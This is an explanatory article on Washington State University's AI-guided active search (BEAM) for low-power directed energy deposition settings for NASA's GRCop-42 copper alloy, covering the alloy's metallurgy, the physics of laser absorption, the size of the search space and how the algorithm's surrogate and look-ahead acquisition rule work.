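# Washington State University's AI-guided search for low-power ways to 3D-print NASA's GRCop-42 alloy

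## The alloy, the printing processes and the August 2026 announcement

GRCop-42 is a copper alloy that NASA developed for the combustion chambers of rocket engines. It conducts heat nearly as well as pure copper and keeps its strength when hot, and engine makers now 3D-print it. On 24 August 2026, Washington State University (WSU) announced that its researchers had used artificial intelligence to find settings for printing the alloy with much less laser power than usual. According to the release on the university's news site, WSU Insider, *Researchers use AI to ‘democratize’ 3D printing of crucial metal alloy* (2026), the team found six working sets of settings in three months, within a limit of 40 experiments. One of the six worked at 500 watts of laser power, which the university presented as a first.

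Azza Fadhel, a doctoral student in computer science, is the first author of the paper behind the announcement, and Jana Doppa, a professor of computer science, led the research. They worked with Nathaniel Zuckschwerdt, Susmita Bose and Amit Bandyopadhyay of the university's School of Mechanical and Materials Engineering, and with the computer scientist Aryan Deshwal of the University of Minnesota. The materials group had already tried 37 sets of settings, all of which had failed. The team used those failures as the first data for a statistical model, which estimated how likely an untried set of settings was to succeed and proposed new trials in small batches.

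The August release describes experiments that had already been published. The paper, *Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys*, by Fadhel, Zuckschwerdt and colleagues (2026), appeared as a preprint on 24 January, the week of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) annual conference in Singapore. It won an Innovative Deployed Application Award there, as the University of Minnesota's *Aryan Deshwal Wins Innovative Deployed Application Award at IAAI Conference* (2026) reported in February, and the version in the AAAI proceedings dates from 14 March. The release adds interviews to the paper's experiments, so the evidence for its claims has to come from the paper. The award was given for a use of AI, and materials scientists would judge the metal by other criteria.

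"Ninety percent of commercial printers cannot print this metal alloy," Doppa told WSU Insider, and the release claims that the new settings would let those machines print it. Whether that is right depends largely on the type of printer, because the two common ways of printing metal with a laser handle copper quite differently.

### What GRCop-42 is

GRCop stands for Glenn Research Copper, after NASA's Glenn Research Center in Ohio. The digits 4 and 2 mean that about 4 of every 100 atoms are chromium and about 2 are niobium, with copper making up the rest. By weight, the alloy is roughly 3 percent chromium and 3 percent niobium.

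Strengthening copper usually lowers its conductivity, because foreign atoms dissolved in the metal make it harder but also scatter the electrons that carry heat. GRCop-42 mostly avoids this because its two additives, chromium and niobium, dissolve well in molten copper but hardly at all in solid copper, and they bind readily to each other. As the melt cools, they leave the copper and form particles of Cr2Nb. This compound has two chromium atoms for each niobium atom, which is why the recipe uses them in that proportion. *Thermophysical properties of additively manufactured (AM) GRCop-42 and GRCop-84* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the metal between the particles as nearly pure copper. That purity matters, as NASA's researchers found that 200 to 250 parts per million of iron were enough to lower the conductivity.

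*Size effect characteristics and influences on fatigue behavior*, a study of thin-walled GRCop-42, describes two ways the particles strengthen the copper. The hard particles block dislocations, line-shaped faults in the crystals whose sliding makes the metal bend permanently. They also pin the boundaries between the crystal grains, which keeps the grains from growing in the heat and weakening the metal.

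All this works only if the Cr2Nb particles are small. They begin to form while the copper around them is still liquid, and they keep growing if the melt cools slowly. In the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *3D-Printed Copper Alloy Can Withstand 6,000 °F*, David Ellis, the NASA engineer who has supervised the alloy's development, says the melt has to cool by more than 10,000 degrees per second to keep the particles smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Otherwise they can reach a centimetre across. A large cast block would cool too slowly, so manufacturers spray the molten alloy into a gas, where it freezes as fine powder, and then consolidate the powder. This suits 3D printing because the printer needs powder anyway, and the small pool of metal under a laser also freezes very fast.

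A rocket's combustion chamber needs the odd combination of properties because of the way engineers cool it. In a regeneratively cooled engine, propellant flows through narrow channels inside the chamber wall before it burns, and carries off the heat that crosses the wall. The difference in temperature between the wall's hot face and the channel is

ΔT = q · d / k,

where q is the heat flowing through each square metre, d the thickness of metal between flame and coolant, and k its thermal conductivity. Take, for illustration, 50 megawatts per square metre and one millimetre of metal. With k at about 330 watts per metre per degree, a fair value for GRCop-42, the difference is some 150 degrees. A hot nickel alloy has a k of about 20, and the same sum gives 2,500 degrees, so the wall would melt. The 6,000 °F (about 3,300 °C) in ASME's title can only be the temperature of the burning gas. Copper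 melts at 1,085 °C, and Mahtabi, Roshan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Scale Mechanical Characterization of Additively Manufactured GRCop-42 and GRCop-84 Alloys*, put the working range of these alloys at up to 800 °C.

Pure copper is conductive enough for the liner but too weak. The liner sits inside a strong outer jacket that stays fairly cool and keeps the liner from expanding as it heats up during firing. Chen and colleagues note that the resulting stress is often enough to permanently deform even the GRCop alloys. Each firing strains the metal locally, sometimes by more than 1 percent, and the repeated strain is one of the main reasons liners fail. A thinner wall would run cooler, as the formula shows, but the wall also has to withstand the pressure.

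NASA began work on this family of alloys in 1987. GRCop-84 came first, with 8 atomic percent chromium and 4 atomic percent niobium, and was intended for reusable engines. Ellis told ASME that, according to his team's research, GRCop-84 would easily meet a goal of 100 missions between services and 500 over an engine's life. GRCop-42 has half as much chromium and niobium, and so about half as many particles. It is somewhat weaker but more conductive, with about 85 percent of the conductivity of standard copper, compared with about 75 percent for GRCop-84. Chen and colleagues report a similar difference, putting GRCop-42's thermal conductivity about 15 percent higher. GRCop-42 also becomes fully liquid at 1,460 °C, about 120 degrees lower than GRCop-84, which makes the powder easier to produce.

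NASA first consolidated the powder by conventional means such as extrusion. By August 2019 its engineers had a printing process for GRCop-42. *GRCop-42 Development and Hot-fire Testing Using Additive Manufacturing Powder Bed Fusion*, a conference paper from that month by Gradl, Protz and colleagues, reported dense prints as strong as the extruded metal and several chambers printed with their cooling channels inside. In March 2023 the company Relativity Space launched a test rocket, Terran 1, whose engines contained printed GRCop. Commercial suppliers also print GRCop-42. Chen and colleagues measured eight blocks from various vendors, who used their own machines and recipes, and estimated that the conductivity of such parts varies by less than 4 percent either way.

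GRCop-42 was an established printing material well before the WSU project began. But those chambers and blocks were made with laser powder bed fusion, while the WSU team used directed energy deposition.

### Two ways to print metal with a laser

Both processes build a part in layers from metal powder and follow a digital model. They differ in how the powder meets the laser.

In laser powder bed fusion (L-PBF), a blade or roller spreads a thin, even layer of powder across a platform before the laser melts any of it. The layer is usually 20 to 100 micrometres thick, at most about the width of a human hair, according to *On the Use of Green and Blue Laser Sources*, a review of copper printing (Khandpur, Giubilini and colleagues, 2024). Mirrors then steer a finely focused beam over the layer, melting the powder wherever the part should be solid at that height and leaving the rest loose. The platform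 drops by the thickness of one layer, the blade or roller spreads fresh powder, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. At the end an operator lifts the part out of the unused powder and cleans it. Because each melted track is narrow, L-PBF can produce fine detail, including the cooling channels of a rocket chamber. The tracks also cool at 10,000 to a million degrees per second as they solidify, fast enough to keep Cr2Nb particles small.

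In directed energy deposition (DED), a laser melts a small pool in the surface of a plate or an existing part, and a nozzle blows powder into the pool on a stream of gas. Other versions of the process feed in a wire instead. As the head moves, the pool moves with it, and the metal behind solidifies into a raised bead. Beads laid side by side make a layer, and the head then rises a little to start the next one. DED has no powder bed and resembles welding more than it does L-PBF. The pool must stay molten because powder that lands on solid metal will bounce off or stick without fusing.

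Mahtabi and colleagues cite deposition rates of 25 cubic centimetres per hour for DED and 5 for L-PBF, but DED is less dimensionally accurate. It is suited to large components and repairs. In their own GRCop-42 samples, the grains averaged 22 micrometres after L-PBF, while some reached nearly half a millimetre after DED, and the L-PBF specimens were stronger. A setting that works in one kind of machine is therefore a poor guide to what will work in the other.

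DED does allow a change of metal partway through a part. The machine at WSU, a commercial five-axis model from FormAlloy, can switch alloys because it has two powder hoppers. Fadhel and colleagues filled one with GRCop-42 and the other with Inconel 718, a nickel alloy common in jet engines, and deposited the copper alloy on top of the nickel alloy. This pairing makes sense in an engine because the copper alloy can carry heat while the nickel alloy bears the load. For a similar purpose, NASA's designs use L-PBF to make a copper liner and then DED to add a strong jacket around it.

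The WSU machine prints in argon, with typically less than 20 parts per million of oxygen in the chamber. Its infrared fibre laser delivers at most 1,000 watts, which is low for GRCop-42. Fadhel and colleagues write that most people who print the alloy choose equipment of 2,000 to 4,000 watts. This can hardly be true of L-PBF, since NASA has used it to print GRCop-42 with 400 watts. For DED, though, copper's physical properties are a good reason to use a powerful laser.

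### Why copper is hard to melt with an infrared laser

Copper reflects infrared light very well, and the fibre lasers in most metal printers emit infrared light at a wavelength of about 1,064 to 1,070 nanometres. According to Khandpur and colleagues, solid copper absorbs about 5 percent of infrared light and liquid copper about 7 percent. Solid copper absorbs between 40 and 60 percent of green light, whose photons carry more energy and interact more strongly with copper's electrons.

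Powder absorbs more than a flat surface does, because light reflected from one grain often strikes another. At the Fraunhofer Institute in Dresden, Gruber, Stepien and colleagues (2021), in *Physical and Geometrical Properties of Additively Manufactured Pure Copper Samples*, measured two pure copper powders with a spectrometer:

| Form of copper | Infrared light absorbed | Green light absorbed |
|---|---|---|
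| Solid (Khandpur and colleagues) | about 5% | 40–60% |
| Powder with larger grains (Gruber and colleagues) | 27% | 72% |
| Powder with smaller grains (Gruber and colleagues) | 32% | 77% |

Other work on powder gives similar values. *Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Copper–Tungsten Powders*, a study of printing at 1,070 nanometres, reports an absorptivity of 22.5 percent for pure copper powder. *Theoretical Analysis of the Process Window for Laser Powder-Bed Fusion* (Ho, Ladani and Razmi, 2026) calculates with values of 27 to 33 percent from the literature. It also states in passing that copper powder absorbs only 3 to 5 percent, but that figure fits flat metal and conflicts with the measurements on powder.

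In DED, the beam passes through a spray of powder and then lands mostly on the melt pool, so the share of its power that is absorbed is probably between the values for liquid and for powder. The copper therefore absorbs perhaps 35 to 160 watts of a 500-watt beam. These figures are for pure copper. GRCop-42 may absorb a little more or less, but it is unlikely to behave very differently because 94% of its atoms are copper.

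The second difficulty begins once the light is in. The conductivity that makes GRCop-42 valuable in an engine also draws heat out of the melt pool and into the surrounding metal. Ho and colleagues work with an old formula, the Rosenthal equation, which gives the temperature around a small heat source moving at a steady speed over a thick block:

T = T₀ + (P / 2πkr) · exp(−v(ξ + r) / 2α).

Here T₀ is the temperature of the cold block, P the absorbed power in watts, k the thermal conductivity, r the distance from the source, v its speed, α the rate at which heat diffuses through the metal, and ξ the position along the direction of travel, negative behind the source. Directly behind the source ξ equals −r, the exponential becomes 1, and the speed drops out. Setting T to the melting point then gives the length of the molten tail:

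L = P / (2πk(T_melt − T₀)).

Both of copper's difficulties appear in this formula, since reflection makes P small and conduction makes k large. If GRCop-42 absorbs 150 watts of a 500-watt beam, which is close to the best case, the tail is about 0.07 millimetres long, hardly longer than one of the larger powder grains that the WSU team used. For a nickel alloy that absorbs the same power, it is about 0.9 millimetres. If the copper absorbs only 35 watts, its tail is less than 0.02 millimetres. These numbers are useful for little beyond comparison, because the formula treats the beam as a point and the part as a large cold block. A real beam has some width, which makes matters worse, while a real part warms up as it grows, which helps. A nickel-alloy base should also help, since it conducts heat far less readily than copper.

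Results for pure copper in L-PBF support this. Gruber and colleagues report that earlier attempts with ordinary 200-watt infrared lasers reached only 83 to 88 percent of full density, with pores making up the rest. Infrared lasers of up to 1,000 watts reached 99.1 to 99.6 percent, but the melt pool remained unstable and the surfaces were poor. The team's own samples, printed with a green laser of at most 500 watts, exceeded 99.95 percent. Ellis told ASME that GRCop alloys were "far easier to print" by L-PBF than other copper-based alloys, which may partly explain why NASA managed with a few hundred watts.

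The two obvious remedies are a stronger infrared laser or a green one. Both mean buying a different machine, and Khandpur and colleagues judge green and blue lasers still too costly for widespread industrial use. Fadhel and colleagues kept their existing infrared laser. They found no established settings for GRCop-42 in DED below 900 watts, and they tested whether their machine could print the alloy at 500 to 700 watts if they changed every other adjustable setting.

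## What a printing configuration is, and how there came to be 100 million

At each laser power, the WSU team varied five other settings. A configuration is one choice of value for all five. Fadhel and colleagues set the ranges and steps with advice from the materials scientists and according to what the machine could do:

| Setting | Range | Step | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder feed rate | 0.01–1.0 revolutions per minute (rpm) | 0.01 | 100 |
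| Gas flow | 3–10 litres per minute | 0.5 | 15 |
| Thickness of Inconel 718 | 0–10, presumably millimetres | 0.2 | 51 |
| Scan speed | 200–1,600 millimetres per minute | 50 | 29 |
| Layer height | 0.05–0.5 millimetres | 0.01 | 46 |

### What the five settings do

The powder feed rate is the feeder's speed in revolutions per minute, which the paper does not convert to grams. Not all the powder ends up in the part. *An Overview of Physical Phenomena* (Piscopo, Atzeni and colleagues, 2022), a review of powder-fed DED, puts the share that enters the melt pool below 30 percent, whereas another review, *State of the Art in Directed Energy Deposition* (2019), cites 70 to 90 percent for a titanium alloy. More powder usually makes a taller bead, but grains in flight also absorb and scatter part of the beam before it reaches the pool. Past a limit that depends on the size of the pool, new grains bounce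 off those already in it.

If the gas carrying the powder flows faster, the stream becomes less concentrated and focuses farther from the nozzle. The grains also spend less time in the beam. Piscopo and colleagues describe a model in which raising the gas velocity from 2 to 6 metres per second changed the powder's temperature by about 700 degrees.

The energy each millimetre of track receives, called the line energy, is the laser power divided by the scan speed. At 500 watts, it is 150 joules per millimetre at the slowest speed in the table and about 19 at the fastest. A faster head makes a cooler melt pool and spreads the powder over a longer track, so the bead is usually thinner.

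In L-PBF, layer height sets how much powder lies in front of the laser. In DED, it is the distance the head rises before starting the next layer, which may be more or less than the height the metal has gained. If the head rises too far each time, the gap to the part widens until the powder and the laser no longer meet at the surface. If it rises too little, the part grows towards the nozzle.

Like the stainless steel plate underneath it, the Inconel base helps keep heat near the melt pool. Its thickness probably matters most for the first few layers of copper, because after that the laser melts copper on top of copper.

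DED has more settings than these. Piscopo and colleagues cite a list of 14 influences on the process, including beam diameter and powder properties. The WSU team kept the part's geometry, the length of the build and the hatching (the pattern of side-by-side tracks) the same throughout. They also set the wait between passes to zero, which gives the part little time to cool and should make copper easier to melt. They state only a maximum spacing between tracks, 1 millimetre.

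### Counting the configurations

Multiplying the numbers of possible values gives the size of the search space:

100 × 15 × 51 × 29 × 46 = 102,051,000.

This is the source of the "more than 100 million" in the university's announcement. That figure covers only one laser power. The team searched at four (950, 700, 600 and 500 watts), which together allow about 408 million configurations.

The total depends heavily on the step sizes. If every step were twice as large, the ranges would stay the same but the count would be

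50 × 8 × 26 × 15 × 23 = 3,588,000,

or 28 times smaller. With steps half as large it would be about 3 billion. Neither change would make GRCop-42 any easier or harder to print.

The steps also have uneven effects. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 rpm doubles the powder, while going from 0.99 to 1.00 adds 1 percent. The grid is therefore needlessly fine at high feed rates and rather coarse at low ones. The configuration that worked at 500 watts has a feed rate of 0.075 rpm, which falls between two steps, so it is not strictly one of the 102 million.

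Fadhel and colleagues used physical constraints to rule out some of the 102 million configurations before the search, though they do not say how many remained.

### Why neighbouring configurations behave alike

If a print fails at a scan speed of 1,600 millimetres per minute, it will most likely fail in the same way at 1,550 with everything else unchanged, because the line energy is just 3 percent higher. It will most likely also fail in the same way with a fifth of a millimetre more Inconel. A single step can change the result close to the boundary between success and failure, but most configurations are not close to it.

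The settings also act largely through a few combinations. *State of the Art in Directed Energy Deposition* collects published settings that worked for nickel, titanium and iron alloys and plots them on only two axes, line energy and powder feed rate. Three regions of the chart are empty. At low energy and high powder feed, the metal probably fails to fuse. At high energy and low powder feed, the beam is likely to bore deep cavities that leave pores. When both are high, the upper powder overheats while shielding what lies below. These causes are inferred from the lack of good results in each region, and the chart includes no copper alloys, so the boundaries cannot be applied to GRCop-42. The chart does suggest that failures occur in large connected regions.

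A simple balance of material points the same way. To build a solid block, the powder that is caught must fill the volume that the head sweeps out:

η · m = ρ · v · h · s.

Here m is the mass of powder fed per minute, η the share that enters the pool, ρ the density of the metal, v the scan speed, h the layer height and s the spacing between tracks. The part grows more slowly than the head rises if there is too little powder, and faster if there is too much. Across the WSU grid, the ratio of feed rate to v · h varies by a factor of 8,000. A great many configurations must therefore fail because they feed far too much or too little powder for the space to be filled, and this is clear without printing each one.

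The problem is still hard because the settings interact. Piscopo and colleagues report that raising the laser power left the layer height unchanged in some studies, reduced it in another and increased it in others, and that the effect of the feed rate on the width of the pool depends on the power. If the settings did not interact, and each print gave a measurable quality, an experimenter could tune one setting at a time and would need at most 100 + 15 + 51 + 29 + 46 = 241 trials. The number actually needed lies somewhere between 241 and 102 million, probably much nearer 241.

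### Brute force as a yardstick

Nobody would have tested all of the "more than 100 million options" that WSU Insider writes AI saved the researchers from having to "painstakingly test". At the team's pace of 40 experiments in three months, testing every option at one laser power would have taken more than 600,000 years.

The paper nevertheless measures efficiency against brute force, which means testing every configuration. It reports that ten experiments at each power explored 10 × 10⁻⁸ of the space, or one ten-millionth, and treats a smaller fraction as better. Any ten experiments, even ten chosen at random, would have explored the same fraction. On the coarser grid of 3.6 million configurations, the same ten would have explored a fraction 28 times larger and so looked 28 times less efficient.

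The difficulty of a search depends on the share of configurations that work and how they are arranged. If one in ten works, ten random picks have a 65 percent chance of including at least one success, whether the grid has a thousand points or a billion. If one in a million works, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. Fadhel and colleagues say successes are rare but do not estimate how rare.

The Washington State researchers built their method on earlier work showing that the size of the search space matters little. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) tested search methods on a database of 118,678 alloys, about 4 percent of which can form a metallic glass. Starting from one known example, their best method found an average of 94.5 glass-formers in 100 queries, while random picks would have found about four.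 Checking less than a thousandth of the database was enough because alloys similar to a glass-former tend to be glass-formers too.

With 500 queries, the method found 466 glass-formers. In databases of a similar size, it found 303 active drug compounds, which were rarer than the glass-formers. The number fell to 276 when Jiang and colleagues described the same compounds using different chemical features, which were worse at placing active compounds near one another. All these tests were run on data with known answers, so they are evidence about searching, not about printing.

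Comparing a search method with random search is a better test of its skill than the fraction of options it tried. In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012), Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for papers from one conference among 38,079 computer science papers. Their best method found 187 in 500 queries, about 6.5 times the 29 expected from random search. They also mention that it had scanned only 1.3 percent of the data, but that isn't evidence of skill because 500 random queries would have scanned the same share.

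### Looking for successes instead of the best setting

Most automated tuning of printers is optimization. The experimenter measures some quality of each print, such as its strength or porosity, and looks for the settings that give the best value. A common method is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and uses it to choose the next trial. The WSU team set itself a different task. Its function f(x) is 1 if configuration x gives a successful print and 0 if it does not, and the objective is

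maximize Σ f(x) over the x in S, where S ⊂ X and |S| ≤ T.

X is the set of all configurations, S is the set the team tries, and T is the maximum number of experiments it can run. The team aims to find as many working configurations as possible within T experiments.

This makes sense for an alloy that the group had never managed to print on its machine, since there is little point in refining a print before getting one to work. But it ignores differences in quality. A flawless block and one that barely passes both count as 1, while a near miss counts as 0, the same as a heap of loose pillars. The team could see such differences, and a caption in the paper describes some of the failed blocks as "improved". The objective also does not reward variety, although Fadhel and colleagues say they wanted a diverse set of configurations. Two successes one step apart on the grid count as much as two at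 opposite ends.

Fadhel and colleagues say they did not use ordinary Bayesian optimization because they wanted many workable configurations rather than a single best one. They also say that Bayesian optimization assumes a continuous quantity with good solutions clustered near the best, whereas successful prints are "rare and randomly scattered across the input space".

Taken literally, the second reason would also rule out the WSU team's own method. Suppose every configuration had the same chance p of working, independently of all the others. Any way of choosing T configurations would then yield pT successes on average, so no model could do better than choosing at random. Garnett and colleagues developed active search for the opposite case, where the result for one item is evidence about others. The WSU method estimates a configuration's chance of success from the five most similar ones already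 tried, which is useful only if similar settings tend to give similar results. The paper's statement that the experts' choice of steps shrank the search space without loss relies on the same assumption.

The successful configurations do not look randomly scattered. Apart from power, one that worked at 700 watts and one that worked at 600 differ only in the thickness of the Inconel, and their other four settings are the same. Two configurations drawn at random from the grid would match on those four settings about once in two million draws. The search method favours configurations close to earlier successes, so it may have produced the match itself, but the similar configuration it chose did work.

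A broader test is the balance of material, measured as the feed rate divided by the product of scan speed and layer height. For all six successes, this ratio lies between 0.0010 and 0.0015 revolutions per square millimetre. Only about an eighth of the grid falls within that band, so six randomly placed points would hardly ever all land there. The materials scientists may have ruled out candidates far from this balance, in which case the band partly reflects what the team was willing to try. The paper does not list the settings that failed, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

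The paper also calls the feasible space "discontinuous", which is easier to defend, because a pass-or-fail result jumps from 0 to 1 even when the metal's density changes smoothly. "Scattered" could also mean that the working configurations form several separate patches. Jiang and colleagues built a small example of this, a square with targets around its centre and in its four corners. A short-sighted search that started at the centre mostly stayed there. A search that planned for its whole budget also explored the corners and found about 40 more targets in 200 queries.

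## How the algorithm chose which configurations to try

The WSU team named its method BEAM, for Bayesian Experimental design for Additive Manufacturing. It is a small statistical method that uses no language model or neural network. BEAM keeps a list of past trials, each marked as a success or a failure, and uses it to calculate which configurations to try next. For each of a very large number of configurations, the computer calculates an estimate that a person could work out with a pocket calculator.

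### The loop

The procedure that Fadhel and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

1. Begin with some configurations that have known results.
2. Fit a surrogate model to those results. This is a cheap statistical model that estimates the chance of success of any untried configuration.
3. Score the untried configurations with an acquisition rule, a formula that turns the estimates into a choice, and select two.
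4. Print both and examine the prints.
5. Add the two results to the list, as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and go back to step 2.

A team without earlier data could start with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a few trials evenly over the range of every setting. The WSU team already had the 37 failed trials from its materials group. Using them required no new trials, but they probably covered the possible settings less evenly, because the materials scientists had presumably chosen each one hoping it would work.

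The loop is closed only in that each result feeds into the next choice; people printed the samples and judged the results. "They would give me back the results, and I liked all of them," Fadhel told WSU Insider, adding that even the failures improved the model. The team ran forty experiments in three months, or about one pair every four or five days, so computing time hardly mattered.

The team ran the loop at 950 watts first and then at 700, 600 and 500, with a budget of ten experiments at each power. If all ten had failed, it would have allowed another ten. The published pseudocode runs for T rounds of B prints each, which with T = 10 and B = 2 would make 20 prints at each power, but the table of results lists ten, so the team probably ran five rounds of two. According to the paper, the team selected pairs until it found a working configuration at a given power. It must have continued past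 that point at 600 watts, because it found three working configurations there and a pair can contain at most two.

### Estimating the chance of success

BEAM's surrogate is a version of k-nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. To estimate the chance that an untried configuration will work, the program looks up the k most similar ones and counts the successes among them. The WSU team set k to 5. The formula comes from Garnett and colleagues:

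p(x) = (γ + s) / (1 + m).

Here x is the untried configuration, m is the number of its tested neighbours, and s is the number of those that succeeded. The constant γ is the prior weight, the chance of success the model assigns to a configuration with no tested neighbours. Garnett and colleagues set it to 0.1. In effect, every configuration starts with one imaginary trial that counts as a tenth of a success, and this trial matters less as real results accumulate.

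Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, adopted the same model. Fadhel and colleagues cite this line of work for their surrogate, but they print neither the formula nor their own value of γ. With γ at 0.1, the estimates are as follows:

| Neighbours with known results | Estimate if none succeeded | Estimate if one succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
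| 2 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

A single success raises the estimate far more than a single failure lowers it. This suits a search in which successes are rare, because another failure adds little information.

The model also needs a measure of how similar two configurations are. The WSU team normalized the settings, which usually means rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1, and then presumably took the straight-line distance between configurations. This gives every setting equal weight, regardless of its effect on the print. Feed rates of 0.01 and 0.02 rpm are only a hundredth of the range apart, so the model treats them as nearly identical, although one delivers twice as much powder. Inconel bases 4 and 8 millimetres thick are 40 times farther apart by this measure, though the difference between them may matter much less. A materials scientist would probably have used other quantities,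 such as line energy or the balance of powder against volume, but the paper doesn't mention any.

### What 37 failures can teach

BEAM needed the prior weight, γ, to start, because all 37 known results were failures. Without it, the estimated chance of success would have been the plain fraction of successes, s/m, which was zero for every configuration, and there would have been no basis for choosing one experiment over another or for running any. With γ in the formula, failures lower a configuration's estimated chance of success but never bring it to zero.

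Ideally they reduce it more for some configurations than for others, so that the search can avoid unpromising ones. Whether this happens depends on which configurations count as neighbours, which the paper doesn't specify.

In the version by Garnett and colleagues, the neighbours of x are the k nearest configurations, whether tried or not. One failure among them lowers the estimate for x from 0.10 to 0.05, while a configuration far from any failure stays at 0.10. This works well if k is large compared with the gaps between trials. Garnett and colleagues used k = 50 on some 38,000 papers. With k = 5 on a grid of 102 million points, each result would affect only the configurations right next to it, so the 37 failures would lower the estimates of only about 200 configurations.

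In the more usual version of the method, the neighbours are the five nearest configurations among those already tried. When all the results so far are failures, every configuration on the grid has five failed neighbours, and every estimate is 0.1/6, or about 0.017. The failures lower all the estimates equally, so they don't show where to look. They become more useful after the first success, which raises the estimate for every configuration that has it among its five nearest results. With 38 results, each is among the five nearest for 5/38 of the grid on average, or roughly 13 million configurations. Failures near the success reduce the number of configurations whose estimates it raises.

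A third version weights each neighbour by its similarity to x. Garnett and colleagues note that their formula allows this, and Jiang and colleagues used such weights for drug compounds. A configuration close to five failures would then get an estimate near 0.017, and one far from all of them would get an estimate near 0.1, so from the first trial the model would favour configurations far from known failures. BEAM may well do something like this, but Fadhel and colleagues don't mention weights and write only that the model estimates success from "local class distributions".

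Every version records a failed print only as 0, so BEAM's model cannot distinguish one kind of failure from another. Fadhel told WSU Insider that some early products "just melted", and the paper's photographs show blocks that came out as loose pillars. An operator who saw a melted block would try less heat next, and one who saw pillars might try more powder or a different speed. Some of the 37 may have been near misses, since *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Approach to Accelerate Discovery of Directed Energy Deposition of GRCop-42*, a journal article on the same project, describes four months of manual trials with "little to no success".

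BEAM also differed from the research it built on because it started without a known success. In their tests on real databases, Garnett and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues began each search with one known success, and their methods searched outward from it. The WSU team had to find its first success using a model designed for searches that already had one.

### When the most promising candidate is the wrong choice

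The obvious way to use the estimates is to try the configuration with the highest one. Computer scientists call this rule greedy because it aims for the best immediate result and ignores what that result would reveal about other configurations.

Garnett and colleagues show what this can cost with three candidates and two trials. Two of the candidates are linked, so that either both work or neither does, and the chance that they work is ε. The third is independent of them and has a higher chance, δ. A greedy searcher tries the third candidate first and then has one trial left for the linked pair, which yields ε + δ successes on average. A searcher who starts with one of the linked pair can follow a success with its certain twin, and can still turn to the third candidate after a failure. The average is then

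2ε + (1 − ε)δ,

which is higher by ε(1 − δ). If ε is 0.3 and δ is 0.4, the greedy searcher expects 0.70 successes and the other 0.88.

Garnett and colleagues also proved that, on some problems, a rule that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can do worse than one that looks further, by an arbitrarily large factor. The gap is smaller on ordinary problems. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, report that the greedy rule tends to get stuck in small groups of successes, but in the drug database that Jiang and colleagues searched, it still found 289 active compounds, compared with 303 for their best method.

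Fadhel and colleagues reject the greedy rule for much the same reason, arguing that it can settle around known working configurations and leave the rest of the space unexplored. This was hardly a danger at the start of their search, because they knew of no working configurations. Their stated goal was to find at least one at each power, and a greedy rule does well at that. In *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) proved that if an experimenter picks each trial in a set greedily, assuming that all the earlier picks fail, the set has close to the best possible chance of containing at least one success. That assumption is true for anyone still looking for a first success, because every earlier trial has failed. Looking further ahead helps when the aim is to collect many successes, which is the objective in the WSU team's mathematics.

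### The acquisition rule

To make the best possible choice, the algorithm would have to plan for every way the remaining experiments could turn out. For each candidate, it would work out what to try next if that candidate succeeds and what to try if it fails, then do the same after each later experiment until none are left. Garnett and colleagues derived this ideal rule, but nobody can compute it except for small problems. The number of cases grows as (2n)^ℓ, where n is the number of candidates and ℓ the number of experiments left. For 102 million candidates and ten experiments, that is about 10⁸³, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

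Looking even a few steps ahead takes a lot of computation. With 38,079 candidates, Garnett and colleagues' program took 166 seconds to make one choice when it looked two steps ahead. They estimated that a choice would take about 146 days with three steps and 30,500 years with four. They cut the four-step calculation to about 12 minutes by discarding candidates that could not turn out best, but four steps are few in a search with hundreds of trials.

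Jiang and colleagues found a shortcut in 2017, which they called efficient nonmyopic search. They pretend that once the next result is in, the experimenter will have to choose all the remaining experiments at once. The best choice is then simply the configurations with the highest estimates, and the expected number of successes is the sum of those estimates. No branching is necessary beyond the next result. BEAM uses this rule, which one can write as

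α(x) = p(x) + p(x) · S₁(x) + (1 − p(x)) · S₀(x).

The first term is the chance that x works. S₁(x) is the sum of the highest estimates among the other untried configurations if x succeeds, and S₀(x) is the same sum if x fails. Each sum includes one configuration for each experiment that would remain after x. The score is therefore an expected number of successes from x and all later experiments, and the rule selects the configuration with the highest score.

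Fadhel and colleagues call the first term exploitation and the rest exploration. Exploration adds to a configuration's score only if the result of testing it could raise the highest estimates and so lead to more successes within the budget. WSU Insider describes this second goal as exploring uncertain areas that could improve the model, which is close but slightly inaccurate, because neither uncertainty nor a more accurate model adds to the score by itself.

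### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that every candidate has an estimate of 0.1 and that three experiments will remain after the next one. The real numbers are unpublished.

Candidate A is isolated, so its result would not change the estimate for any other candidate. Whether A works or not, the three best remaining estimates are 0.1 each, and A scores

0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.40.

Candidate B has several untried neighbours. If B works, which has a chance of 0.1, their estimates rise to 0.55, the figure in the table above for one tested neighbour that succeeded. The three best then add up to 1.65. If B fails, its neighbours become less promising, but plenty of other candidates remain at 0.1, and the three best add up to 0.30. B therefore scores

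0.1 + 0.1 × 1.65 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.535.

A greedy rule would rate the two candidates equal. The look-ahead rule scores B higher by 0.135, or 0.045 for each of the three remaining experiments. With nine experiments left, and enough neighbours to use them on, the lead would be 0.405. With none left, it would be zero, because there would be no experiments in which to use what B revealed. The rule therefore shifts from exploring to collecting as the budget runs out, without having to be manually adjusted.

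The rule can even pass over a candidate that is more likely to work. If A's chance is 0.2 instead of 0.1, A scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.50, but B's score also rises, to 0.625, because A would still be available after a failure at B. The rule picks A only when the next experiment is the last.

Almost all of the 102 million configurations on the WSU grid have many close neighbours whose estimated chance of success would rise if the configuration worked. If the model used no distance weights, nearly all of them would have had the same score before the first success, and the rule would have had no basis for choosing among them. In that case, something else must have determined the first pairs, perhaps a shorter list of candidates, how the program broke ties, or the materials scientists' judgement.

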